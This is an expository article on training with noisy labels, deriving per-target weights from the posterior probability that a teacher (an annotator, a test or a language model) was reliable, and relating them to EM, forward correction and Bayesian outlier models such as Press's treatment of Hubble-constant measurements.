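# Weighting training targets by the probability that the teacher is reliable

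## What an unreliable teacher is and what a learner can do about it

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from inputs paired with the outputs it should give. Those outputs may come from a person paid to label photographs, a laboratory test, a program that checks answers, or another, usually larger, model. All of these sources make mistakes, and their wrong outputs have the same form as their correct ones. One response is reliability weighting, which estimates, for each output, the probability that the source was reliable on that occasion, and gives outputs with a high probability more influence on training.

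The *teacher* is the source of the outputs, the *student* is the model in training, and the *target* is what the student should output for one input. *Label noise*, meaning differences between the labels given and the true labels, is common. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of the share of wrong labels in real datasets, which range from 8.0% to 38.5%. Experts' labels are noisy too. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of the eye that doctors had graded for diabetic damage. Different doctors agreed with each other 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again agreed with the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time.

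### A hurried annotator

Suppose an annotator sorts photographs into cats, dogs and fish. Let x be a photograph, y the animal actually in it, and ỹ the label the annotator types. Usually ỹ equals y, but occasionally the annotator's attention slips and they label a dog as a cat. Training uses x and ỹ, while y remains unknown. For each photograph, the student outputs a probability p_θ(k | x) for every label k, where θ is the student's adjustable parameters. Training changes θ so that these probabilities fit the targets better.

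The usual measure of fit is *cross-entropy*. For a single label it is −log p_θ(ỹ | x), which is close to zero when the student gives that label a probability near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. So a wrong label has its largest effect on a student that was confidently right. When the target is a distribution q over the labels, the cross-entropy is the average −Σ q(k) log p_θ(k | x). *KL divergence* is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q, and it is zero exactly when the student's distribution matches q. With q fixed, the two differ by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other.

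A *prior* probability is the probability before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability after seeing it. Say 30% of the photographs show cats, and the annotator types "cat" for 90% of the cats and 10% of the other animals. The prior probability of a cat is 0.3. The annotator labels 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 of all the photographs "cat", and the 0.27 are actually cats, so the posterior for a photograph with that label is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. Reliability weights are also posteriors, but they concern the annotator's state rather than the animal. Each weight is the probability that an unobserved reliability variable I equals 1, where I = 1 means that the target came from the process worth learning from.

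### Kinds of label noise

What the student can recover depends on how the teacher errs. The standard description of these errors is a *transition matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each observed label for each true class.

Noise is *uniform* (or symmetric) when every wrong label is equally likely. With c classes and a noise rate τ, the right label appears with probability 1 − τ and each wrong one with probability τ/(c − 1). An annotator who sometimes hits a random key produces roughly this kind of noise. *Class-conditional* noise depends on the true class. In an example from Song and colleagues, a dog is more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish". In the extreme case, called pair noise, all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. With only two classes, the noise has two rates: true positives get the wrong label at rate ε₊ and true negatives at rate ε₋. Theorists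 usually require ε₊ + ε₋ < 1, because when the sum is exactly 1, both classes are labeled "positive" equally often and the label carries no information. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that one of the two rates may still exceed one half, which can happen when an earlier, biased model supplies the labels.

*Instance-dependent* noise varies with the input. For example, an annotator may label sharp photographs correctly but guess at dark ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example. It requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 at every input x, so that labels are informative for each kind of input, not just on average. Human labels probably have this kind of noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected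 human labels for two standard image datasets, tested them statistically, and found that the errors depended on image features and differed substantially from synthetic class-conditional noise. Methods also performed very differently on human and synthetic noise, so results on synthetic noise are weak evidence of how a method will perform with a human teacher.

Finally, noise may be *adversarial*, meaning that someone chooses the errors to do damage. The amount of damage depends on what the adversary controls, as the poisoning case below shows.

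### Why random errors dilute and consistent errors mislead

Take two classes and a teacher that flips each label independently with probability η. A classifier whose true error rate is R disagrees with the observed label in two situations: the label is right and the classifier wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the classifier right, with probability η(1 − R). The total is

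η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, the expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels rises with the true error rate R, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is, in expectation, also the one that best fits the truth. Diochnos traces the argument to Angluin and Laird's 1988 work. Noise shrinks the differences between classifiers. With η = 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels 23% and 26% of the time, a difference of three points instead of five. Telling them apart therefore takes more examples. The sample size in the corresponding theorem grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is a factor of about 2.8 at a noise rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

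In a well-known 2017 demonstration, Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with known true labels. Before training, they changed each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine other digits at random. They did this only once per experiment, so the student saw the same wrong labels on every pass through the data and couldn't average them out by repetition. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test digits. With half the training labels wrong, it misread 2.29%. With 80% wrong, it misread 8.23%, so the student was still far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

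A learner needs more examples when the labels are noisy. Guan and colleagues calculated that a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044 nats (a unit of information) about the true digit, against 2.3 for a correct one. On that basis 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,148 clean ones, and in practice about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) diluted the correct labels further, adding 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one, and still got above 90% accuracy. They attribute this to the random labels pushing the parameters in conflicting directions and roughly cancelling, which leaves a small signal from the correct ones.

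Guan and colleagues say their result holds "provided the teacher's errors are random". The condition matters because random errors can leave the correct label the most common. For example, among images that look like a 7, a teacher with 80% uniform noise labels 20% as "7" and about 9% as each other digit. If the teacher labeled all of that 80% as "1" instead, the student would learn to call sevens ones, and more data would reinforce the error. For ten classes, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) puts the tipping point at 90% wrong labels under uniform noise, and at 50% when each class's errors go to one other class. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below the uniform threshold, classifiers whose estimates converge as data accumulate still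 reach the best possible accuracy, so they need no remedy in the limit of unlimited data.

In real, finite training sets, consistent errors reduce accuracy well before the tipping point. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model that picks one option from a list, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They corrupted 548 of the 2,818 labels in two ways. Changing them to random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing each to the option that clean models most often confused with the right answer lowered it by 7.4. On their fitted learning curve, the randomly corrupted set was equivalent to about 1,098 clean rows and the consistently corrupted set to about 455. These are single runs, and the second kind of noise was both more concentrated and more plausible, so the experiment can't show which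 property did the harm. The result also conflicts somewhat with that of Rolnick and colleagues, who saw little extra damage from errors biased towards confusable digits so long as the correct label stayed slightly ahead. Dataset size may explain the difference, since a narrow majority is easier to detect with tens of thousands of images than with a few thousand rows.

When the teacher is a language model, its errors look much more like the consistent kind. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had language models mark names in text, such as those of people, places and chemicals, then trained smaller students on those labels. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of marks that are right.

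| Dataset | Student trained on language-model labels | Difference from the language model itself | Difference from a student trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 65.5 | −0.7 | −16.5 |
| NoiseBench | 84.4 | +0.9 | −10.4 |
| CDR | 71.2 | −3.0 | −14.2 |
| Wikigold | 70.3 | −3.1 | −9.4 |

The students could score 9 to 17 points higher with clean labels, so limited capacity did not hold them near the teacher's score. Unlike the MNIST student, none of them far outperformed their teacher.

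Errors that cluster in one region of the inputs can do harm at still lower rates. On synthetic data, Oyen and colleagues concentrated the flips on the clearest examples of each class, far from any true boundary. Accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong, because the student drew a new boundary around the corrupted region. An adversary can exploit the same effect. In an example from Diochnos, the inputs fall into groups and the learner gives each group its majority label. An adversary who can choose which labels to flip can make the learner wrong on 10% of inputs by flipping just over half the labels in groups that cover 10% of the data, which is little more than 5% of all labels. If the adversary can tamper only with a random selection of labels, a learner with enough data can tolerate tampering at any rate below one half.

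### The possible responses

The simplest response is to trust every target equally. This is often good enough when the noise is uniform and data is plentiful, and it is the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat.

A second option is to discard suspicious targets with a *gate*, a rule that accepts or rejects each one outright. But hard, correct examples also look suspicious, and Song and colleagues note that older cleaning methods tended to remove too many of them. The difficulty is knowing which targets are wrong. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the true labels of NoiseBench to exclude all the wrong labels, and only those, from training, the students scored almost as well as they do with clean data.

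Weighting keeps every target but multiplies its loss by a number, typically between 0 and 1. A gate is the special case that uses only 0 and 1. Song and colleagues criticize weighting methods because someone has to choose the weighting function by hand, and the right choice varies with the noise and the data. Deriving the weight from an explicit model of the teacher is meant to address this problem, but someone still has to choose the model's assumptions.

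A learner can also correct the loss. In the common "forward" version, the student predicts the true label, the transition matrix converts this into a prediction of the label the teacher would give, and the loss compares that prediction with the teacher's actual label ỹ. This leaves ỹ unchanged, but the quality of the result is limited by the accuracy of the matrix. Under some noise models, this correction and a reliability weight agree.

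The last option is to replace the target, usually with a mixture αỹ + (1 − α)ŷ, where ỹ is the teacher's label, ŷ is the student's current prediction, and α is the confidence in the teacher's label. This can repair labels that a gate would throw away. But when many classes are easy to confuse, the student may train on its own mistakes.

Suppose an annotator labels every dog on a beach as a cat. If nothing else in the data or in what is known about the annotator contradicts those labels, no weighting method can separate them from correct ones. To tell them apart, the learner needs a second teacher, a few labels known to be correct, or an assumption about how errors differ from correct labels.

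Someone who wants to weight targets therefore starts by modeling the teacher, stating what its labels look like when it is reliable and when it isn't. They then derive the weight this model implies, estimate the reliability that the weight needs as input, and apply the weight in training. Finally, they compare the student with one trained on the same targets unweighted. The weighted student may do worse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues masked doubtful labels using a single confidence threshold for all kinds of error, the average score on their chemical and disease data fell from 69.6 with ordinary training to 64.4.

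## Deriving the weight from a model of the teacher

Suppose the hurried annotator now sorts photographs into cats, dogs, fish and birds. Usually they look at the photograph and type the name of the animal in it, but sometimes they press a key without looking. The reliability variable I equals 1 when they look and 0 when they don't, and nobody records its value.

### The mixture and its posterior

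Let π be the prior probability that the annotator looks. The student's prediction p_θ(ỹ | x) stands in for the true conditional distribution, meaning the labels that an annotator who looked would give to photographs like x. The noise component u(ỹ) is the distribution of the labels when they don't look. The probability of label ỹ on photograph x is then

π p_θ(ỹ | x) + (1 − π) u(ỹ).

Statisticians call this a *mixture*, because each label comes from one of two distributions and the observer sees only the result. Bayes' rule gives the reliability posterior, which is the share of that total due to looking:

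w = π p_θ(ỹ | x) / [π p_θ(ỹ | x) + (1 − π) u(ỹ)].

If π = 0.7 and the careless key presses fall evenly on the four labels, then u = 1/4 and the noise term is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. When the student gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.63/0.705, or about 0.89.

| Student's probability for the given label | Weight w | Probability that the label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
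| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

w/(1 − w) = [π/(1 − π)] × [p_θ(ỹ | x)/u(ỹ)].

The odds that the teacher is reliable start at 7 to 3. Observing a label multiplies them by the student's probability for that label divided by the noise probability. If the student gives every label a probability of a quarter, this ratio is 1 and every weight stays at 0.7, so training proceeds as it would without weights, but with smaller steps. If the student gives the observed label a probability of 1, the weight rises only to 0.90, because a random key press could have produced the same label.

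The noise component affects the weight as much as the student's prediction does. Suppose the careless annotator's thumb rests near the "cat" key, so that u is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.1 for each of the others. A label to which the student gives a probability of 0.05 then gets a weight of 0.14 if it is "cat" and 0.54 if it is "bird". The "bird" label is better evidence that the annotator looked, because careless presses rarely produce it.

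Both π and u may depend on the input. For example, π may be lower for dark photographs. If the careless errors also depend on the true animal, the model needs a transition matrix, because even an unreliable label then contains some information about the photograph.

### Reliable labels and correct labels

A label typed without looking can still be right. In the mixture, a label is correct with probability w + (1 − w) p_θ(ỹ | x), because the annotator either looked or made a guess that happens to match the animal. This probability, given in the table's last column, is well above the weight when the student agrees with the label and almost equal to it when the student strongly disagrees.

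*A Bayesian Boosting Model* (Lorbert, Blei and colleagues, 2012) uses the same mixture and illustrates it with the confusing "butterfly" ballot in Florida's 2000 presidential election. It models a confused voter as one whose vote is independent of their intention. Some of these votes go to the intended candidate by luck, but they still contain no information about how intentions turn into votes.

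The difference between reliability and accuracy matters when someone estimates π by checking the teacher's labels. Suppose an expert checks 1,000 of the annotator's labels and finds 775 correct. A quarter of the careless labels are right by chance, so π is 0.7. Using 0.775 would give a label with probability 0.05 a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.32. The gap between accuracy and π is wider with two classes, where π is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a teacher who is right 60% of the time is reliable only 20% of the time.

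Random flipping between two labels at rate η is therefore a special case of the mixture, as Lorbert and colleagues point out for their model. It corresponds to π = 1 − 2η and u = 1/2. Random flips also shrink the measured difference between two classifiers by this same factor of 1 − 2η.

### The gradient identity

So far the weight is only a probability. The reason for multiplying the loss by it comes from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Under the mixture, that means minimising −log[π p_θ(ỹ | x) + (1 − π) u(ỹ)] over the training set. Training adjusts θ along the gradient, and since ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ, the chain rule gives

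∇ log[π p_θ + (1 − π) u] = π ∇p_θ / [π p_θ + (1 − π) u] = w ∇ log p_θ.

So the gradient of the mixture loss is exactly w times the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy. This weight replaces the hand-picked function that Song and colleagues objected to.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the mixture loss can't exceed −log 0.075, or about 2.6, because a careless key press could always have produced the label. This limits how much one wrong label can add to the loss when the student was confidently right.

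An implementation has to treat w as a constant when it computes the gradient. If it also differentiates through w, training can reduce the product w × (−log p_θ) by giving the label even less probability, which makes w smaller. For the label at 0.05 in the table, this effect is about twice as large as the ordinary pull towards the label, so training lowers the label's probability instead of gently raising it.

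### Expectation-maximisation

The weights and the student depend on each other, so *expectation-maximisation* (EM) updates them in turn. The expectation step holds the student fixed and computes w for every label. The maximisation step holds the weights fixed and refits the student to the weighted cross-entropy. It can also re-estimate the noise model by setting π to the average of the weights and u(k) to the share of label k when each label counts as 1 − w.

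Neither step can lower the likelihood. Write a for π p_θ and b for (1 − π)u. For any number w between 0 and 1,

log(a + b) ≥ w log(a/w) + (1 − w) log(b/(1 − w)),

with equality exactly when w = a/(a + b), the posterior. The expectation step chooses the w at which the right-hand side touches the log-likelihood. The maximisation step then raises the right-hand side, and the log-likelihood, which can't be below it, must rise at least as much.

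Enough contrary labels can correct a confidently wrong student, even if the weights initially favor its error. For example, suppose the student can't tell apart a large set of cat photographs and gives each a probability of 0.99 of being a dog and 0.01 of being a cat. The annotator, with π = 0.7 and u = 1/4, has labeled 77.5% of them "cat" and 7.5% each "dog", "fish" and "bird". The "cat" labels get a weight of only 0.085, against 0.90 for the "dog" labels, but there are about ten times as many of them. Multiplying share by weight gives 0.066 for "cat" and 0.068 for "dog", so the refitted student gives "cat" a probability of 0.49. After another round, that probability rises to 0.91.

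Modern training usually takes one gradient step on a small batch with freshly computed weights, rather than refitting the student completely at each round. By the gradient identity, this is ordinary gradient descent on the mixture loss. Lorbert and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm by Krause and Singer that used EM to construct a classifier while updating an estimate of the noise. The algorithm Lorbert and colleagues propose computes similar weights but also approximates a probability distribution over the other unknowns. It performed about as well as AdaBoost, a standard method for combining many simple classifiers that is sensitive to wrong labels. The noise estimates were informative but didn't make the classifier much more accurate.

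If the student is flexible, π cannot be estimated this way from the labels alone. The annotator's 77.5% of "cat" labels could come from a teacher that is 70% reliable, with a student that is certain of cats, or from a perfectly reliable teacher and a set of photographs of which 77.5% show cats. A flexible student can represent either explanation, and both have the same likelihood. Choosing between them requires something besides the labels, such as a limit on what the student can represent, a trusted sample, or an assumption that every photograph has one clear answer.

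### A derivation without a model of the labels

When a language model is the teacher, the target is often its whole distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), so there is no single label to compare with a noise component. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, derive a weight for this case. They work with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies a target at each token. Their teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt includes a reference solution. They set I = 1 at a token when matching the teacher's target there helps the student preserve or recover a correct solution.

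Let D be the KL divergence from the teacher's target distribution q to the student's prediction. The ideal loss would count only the reliable targets, which makes it the average E[I·D]. Nobody observes I, but the *tower property* of expectations makes it possible to take the average in two stages, first among all cases with the same context c and then over contexts. Within one context D is a fixed number, so

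E[I·D] = E[ E[I·D | c] ] = E[ Pr(I = 1 | c) · D ].

Weighting each token by the probability that its target is reliable therefore gives the same expected loss as an oracle that dropped the unreliable targets. The equation is exact for any fixed student, but it doesn't specify the probability, which Liu and colleagues approximate using the token's position in the student's answer.

Taking D outside the inner average requires a context that includes everything D depends on. Liu and colleagues therefore include the teacher's prompt as well as the student's text, because the target can change with the reference solution while the student's text stays the same. Suppose that at some point in an answer two reference solutions are equally likely. With one, the target is reliable 90% of the time and D is 0.2. With the other, it is reliable 30% of the time and D is 2. The ideal loss is half of 0.18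 plus half of 0.6, or 0.39. Someone who ignored the prompt would multiply the average reliability, 0.6, by the average divergence, 1.1, and get 0.66. This is too high because the unreliable targets here are furthest from the student, and using the same weight for both prompts gives those targets too much influence.

The same argument applies to an annotator's labels. The loss −log p_θ(ỹ | x) depends on ỹ, so the context must include ỹ, and the weight becomes Pr(I = 1 | x, ỹ). If the annotator behaves as the mixture assumes, this weight is given by the formula for w, with the true conditional distribution replacing the student's estimate.

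### What each kind of weight optimises

These derivations produce two kinds of weights, which have very different effects on what the student learns. Some, such as w, depend on the particular label, while others, such as weights based on position in an answer, depend only on the context.

Let p̃(k | x) be the frequency with which the teacher gives label k to input x, and let v(x, k) be any weight that doesn't change during training. At input x, the student minimises −Σ p̃(k | x) v(x, k) log p_θ(k | x). This is a cross-entropy whose target is the product p̃(k | x) v(x, k), so the loss is lowest when the student predicts that product, rescaled to sum to 1.

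Weights that depend on the label change the product's shape. For example, a blurred photograph could show a cat (probability 0.8) or a dog (probability 0.2), and the annotator has π = 0.7 and u = 1/4.

| Label | True probability | Frequency among the annotator's labels | Exact weight | Frequency × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.215 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
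| Fish | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 0.7. Dividing its entries by that sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, the true distribution. A student trained without the weights would learn the annotator's frequencies and put 15% of its probability on fish and birds.

Weighting each label by the probability that it is correct would also work in this example, but not for the annotator whose thumb rests near the "cat" key. On a photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the student would learn to predict 55% "cat" and 45% "dog", because lucky guesses are more common for "cat" and this weighting includes them as evidence.

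Recovering the true distribution also requires the correct noise component, u. Suppose the annotator always types "cat" when they don't look, and 30% of the labels on photographs of dogs are "cat". An unweighted student learns to give "cat" a probability of 30% on these photographs. A student that fits the mixture with the correct u gives "cat" zero probability. If u instead gives each label 1/4, the student still gives "cat" about 26%, because evenly spread key presses can't account for so many "cat" labels.

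A weight that depends only on the context is the same for every label of an input, so it cancels in the rescaling. Wherever the weight is positive, the best prediction is therefore the teacher's own distribution, including its errors. For example, the best prediction on the dark photographs is the same with a weight of 0.01 as with a weight of 1, and only a weight of zero removes the teacher's influence on it.

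Such weights can still help, because no real student reaches the best prediction at every input. A student with too little capacity may have to give the same prediction for two inputs. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the positive class on those inputs are 0.9 and 0.2. With equal weights, the student's best prediction is the average, 0.55. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.725, which is closer to the more reliable target. Training may also stop early, when the student has fitted the heavily weighted inputs but made little progress on the others. And because the same parameters serve all inputs, bad labels on dark photographs can affect the student's predictions on sharp ones. Lower weights on the dark photographs reduce that effect.

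Label-dependent weights have much less effect if the student can memorise the labels. When each photograph is different and has a single label, a sufficiently flexible student can minimise the weighted loss, for any set of positive weights, by giving every observed label a probability of 1. The student still learns a label with a weight of 0.09, only more slowly. The correction in the table works when the student has to make similar predictions for similar photographs, so that the labels on some of them can outweigh a wrong label on another.

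### The shift towards reliable inputs

Both kinds of weight also change how much each input counts. The weighted loss E[Pr(I = 1 | x) · D] equals the overall reliability rate times the average loss among reliable cases. The inputs in those cases follow a different distribution from the one the data came from.

Suppose 80% of the photographs are sharp and 20% are dark, and the annotator is reliable on 90% of the sharp ones and 30% of the dark ones. The total weight is then 0.72 for the sharp photographs and 0.06 for the dark ones, so the student trains as if only 8% of photographs were dark. If 20% of the photographs users later send it are dark, it will have trained too little on dark photographs, which may well be the ones it most needs to train on.

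When label-dependent weights are exact, their average at an input x equals π(x), the annotator's reliability there. They therefore cause a shift only if π varies with the input, and it is the same shift that a context-only weight causes. Dividing w by π(x) removes this shift and keeps the correction to the labels, and the result is an importance weight. The division also raises the weight of reliable-looking labels on dark photographs, so a few of them can dominate training when π(x) is small.

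Weights computed from an imperfect student add their own shift. In the EM example, the weights averaged only 0.13 on the photographs where the student mistook cats for dogs, although the annotator was as reliable there as anywhere. Gradient steps don't rescale the total weight as a full refit does, so the student learns slowly where it is most wrong.

### Averaging over reliability

The formula for w treats π, u and the student's parameters as known, although they are all estimates. A fully Bayesian treatment gives each a probability distribution and averages over these distributions.

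Statisticians developed this approach to handle outliers, measurements that lie far from the rest. Box and Tiao proposed the first Bayesian solution in 1968, according to *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016). In their model, the errors of good and bad measurements come from two normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with a larger variance for the bad ones. *A Bayesian Look at Diagnostics in the Univariate Linear Model* (Guttman and Peña, 1992) describes the resulting estimate as a weighted average of 2ⁿ separate estimates, one for each way of dividing n measurements into good and bad. For 32 measurements, that is over four billion estimates. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) quote an earlier assessment that such models were usable only on small samples, unless one assumed at most two outliers. To get around this limit, Verdinelli and Wasserman used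 Gibbs sampling, which draws random values for the unknowns in turn instead of computing every estimate.

Box and Tiao averaged over which measurements were bad, but not over how common bad measurements are. Sivia, in *Dealing with Duff Data*, finds this a little odd, since they averaged over other unknowns. Box and Tiao preferred to repeat the analysis with different settings and see how much the answer changed. Bailey and Box (1980), in *The Duality of Diagnostic Checking and Robustification in Model Building*, did this for a 32-run experiment on the wear of a metal coating. They assumed a bad measurement has five times the usual standard deviation and varied the rate of bad measurements from 0 to 10%. The estimated average wear fell from 4.36 to 4.25, about a third of its standard deviation, so the rate made little difference to that estimate.

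An astronomical dispute shows what averaging over the rate itself involves. In the 1990s, published measurements of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, disagreed by far more than their stated errors allowed. Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, combined 13 of them. Let H₀ be the true value and π the probability that a measurement has accurate error bars. Gᵢ is the probability of measurement i if its error bar is accurate, and Bᵢ its probability under a much wider normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 30. His formula is

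P(H₀ | data) ∝ P(H₀) ∫ P(π) ∏ᵢ [π Gᵢ + (1 − π) Bᵢ] dπ.

The bracket is the same mixture as before, with one factor per measurement. Multiplying out the 13 brackets would give one term for each of the 2¹³ ways to divide the measurements into good and bad, so computing the product covers them all without listing them. Press credits his colleague Chris Kochanek with pointing this out. The result was a 95% interval of 66 to 82 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and a 50% interval of 72 to 77. Most of the measurements came out about 75% likely to be right. The distribution of π, the reliability rate, also peaked at around 75%, but it had a tail reaching down to zero, so 13 measurements left π quite uncertain.

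In the conventional average, each measurement is weighted by one over the square of its stated error, so anyone can pull the result towards their own value by stating an unrealistically small error. Press notes that the mixture removes this incentive. Suppose a measurement lies 15 units from the consensus and π is 0.75. With a stated error of 10, the probability that the measurement is reliable is 0.77. With a stated error of 5, it drops to 0.18, and with 3, to about 1 in 8,000. Similarly, in classification, a label counts less the more confidently the student predicts a different one.

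The formula has no such protection against repetition because it treats errors as independent. Press warns that someone could "stuff the ballot box" with many consistent but wrong measurements. Kochanek also suggested giving each measurement its own reliability probability in place of a shared π. If all values of that probability from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, every bracket becomes (Gᵢ + Bᵢ)/2, which is the same as fixing π at one half. A shared π lets agreement among the other measurements affect each one's estimated reliability, though the two versions gave similar best estimates on real data.

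Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, apply the same model to fitting a straight line. In their example, ordinary least squares gives a slope of 2.24 on 16 good points and 1.08 when four bad points are included. They add a good-or-bad indicator for each point, a rate of bad points, and a mean and variance for the bad points. Summing over the indicators gives the mixture, and averaging over the other three unknowns gives a distribution for the slope and intercept alone. They recommend taking the best line from this averaged distribution. The single most probable setting of all five parameters can give a different line, because it doesn't depend on how many other settings of the bad-point parameters are almost as probable.

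They also argue that the model of the bad points needn't be accurate, since most of the benefit comes from having one at all. That is reasonable for lines, because a point far from the line is so improbable as a good measurement that almost any broad distribution explains it better. It is much less true of labels, because a choice among four classes has no equivalent of a point far from the line. An inaccurate u can achieve little there, as in the example of the annotator who always types "cat".

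### Weights as unknowns in their own right

Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, dispense with the noise component altogether. They raise the likelihood ℓ of each observation to the power of its own weight, which multiplies its log-likelihood by that weight. They then treat the weights as unknowns with a prior that favours values near 1. Lowering a weight improves the fit to an improbable observation but incurs a penalty from the prior, so it pays only when the observation is very improbable. With one prior, a gamma distribution that they use for theory but don't recommend in practice, the most probable weight is

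ŵ = (a − 1)/(b − log ℓ),

where a and b are settings of the prior. For comparison with the mixture, set a = 2 and b = 1 and let ℓ be the student's probability for the given label. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01 then yield weights of 0.90, 0.25 and 0.18, against 0.89, 0.32 and 0.09 from the mixture. For still less probable labels, the mixture weight falls in proportion to the probability itself, while this one falls only with its logarithm. Both keep the influence of a single wild observation small, but the mixture comes much closer to discarding it.

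In one simulation, a network router's wait for data averaged 5 units normally and 50 during failures, which occurred a quarter of the time. The ordinary model estimated 18, with high confidence. The reweighted model estimated 5 and assigned weights close to zero to the failures.

These weights measure agreement with the model, so an accurate observation can get a low weight. Wang and colleagues also fitted a recommendation model to a million film ratings without adding any errors. Reweighting improved the average log-likelihood on held-out data from −1.68 to −1.53. It discounted film enthusiasts who watched many films across many genres, because their records were accurate but of little use for learning which films go together. In another simulation, they fitted a single model of inherited colour blindness to data from both men and women, with sex missing from the data. The reweighted model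 recovered the pattern for men, the larger group, by discounting data from the women, so it would have been badly wrong as an estimate for women. Any weight that depends on the student's own predictions, including w, risks discounting unusual but accurate targets.

### What a single estimate loses

A *plug-in* weight is computed from single best estimates of π, u and θ. For given values of those three, the mixture already averages over whether each label is reliable, and the gradient identity shows that multiplying by w does this exactly. A gate instead treats each label as either reliable or unreliable. The plug-in weight leaves out only the uncertainty in the estimates, but that uncertainty can be considerable.

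Part of the uncertainty in the weight comes from uncertainty about π. For a label with probability 0.05 in the four-class example, the weight is 0.17 if π is 0.5 and 0.64 if π is 0.9. A distribution for π as wide as the one Press found would include both values of π.

The student's own predictions may be just as uncertain. Suppose two students fit the earlier data equally well, but one gives the next label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. A plug-in weight is 0.89 or 0.09, depending on which student training produced. The full calculation gives 0.81, which is much nearer the higher figure because the label is evidence for the student that gave it the higher probability.

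Separate weights also can't express that either of two labels may be reliable, but not both. Sivia computes the distribution of an unknown quantity after two measurements that strongly disagree. It has two peaks, since one of the measurements is probably bad but nothing indicates which. A third measurement begins to show which one is bad. The same problem arises when the annotator labels a photograph twice, once as "cat" and once as "dog", and the student considers the two animals equally likely. The formula for w gives each label a weight of 0.82. But the photograph shows one animal, so at most one label can be reliable, and the exact probability that each is reliable is 0.45.

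Two-peaked distributions also make fitting harder. Sivia searched for the best line under the good-and-bad model by starting from the least-squares answer and improving it step by step. This was far less successful than with a model that had no separate class of bad data. When the search worked, it greatly improved the slope estimate. On simulated data with a true slope of 10, the good-and-bad model gave 9.7 ± 0.9 and least squares gave −1.5 ± 0.8.

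Press averaged over one physical constant and one reliability rate, and Hogg and colleagues over a handful of parameters. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, so computing an exact average is infeasible. The example of the two students suggests an approximation, which is to train several students, average their predictions for the given label, and compute the weight from that average. Averaging the two students' predictions first gives the correct weight of 0.81, while computing a weight for each student and averaging the weights gives 0.49.

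## When weighting agrees with the classical corrections for label noise

Several corrections for noisy labels do not use a reliability variable. Most change the training loss so that minimising it on noisy labels produces the student that ordinary training would produce on clean labels. One of them, forward correction, has exactly the same gradient as the mixture loss when careless labels follow a fixed distribution. The methods give different results when the teacher mislabels some classes more often than others, or is wrong more often than right.

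### Random flips and the number of examples

Random flips at rate η multiply the difference between two classifiers' error rates by 1 − 2η. Angluin and Laird's 1988 analysis works out how much data this costs a learner who has N classifiers, one of them perfect, and picks the one that disagrees least often with the labels. A classifier with true error rate a disagrees with them more often than the perfect one does, by (1 − 2η)a. If every measured disagreement rate is within half that gap of its true value, no classifier with an error rate of a or more can come out best. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives a sufficient number of examples:

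m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / [a²(1 − 2η)²],

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 1,000 classifiers and both a and δ set to 0.05, the formula gives about 23,500 examples at a noise rate of 20% and 212,000 at 40%. These figures are pessimistic. According to Diochnos, Laird later proved a bound that grows with 1/a instead of 1/a².

The guarantee limits how many examples are needed, but not how much computing time. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case), even for rules that label an input positive when every feature on some list is present. In practice, learners minimise a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, and the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) cites a result that even mild random flipping can leave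 a low-capacity student, such as a linear model, doing little better than guessing.

### Two unequal noise rates

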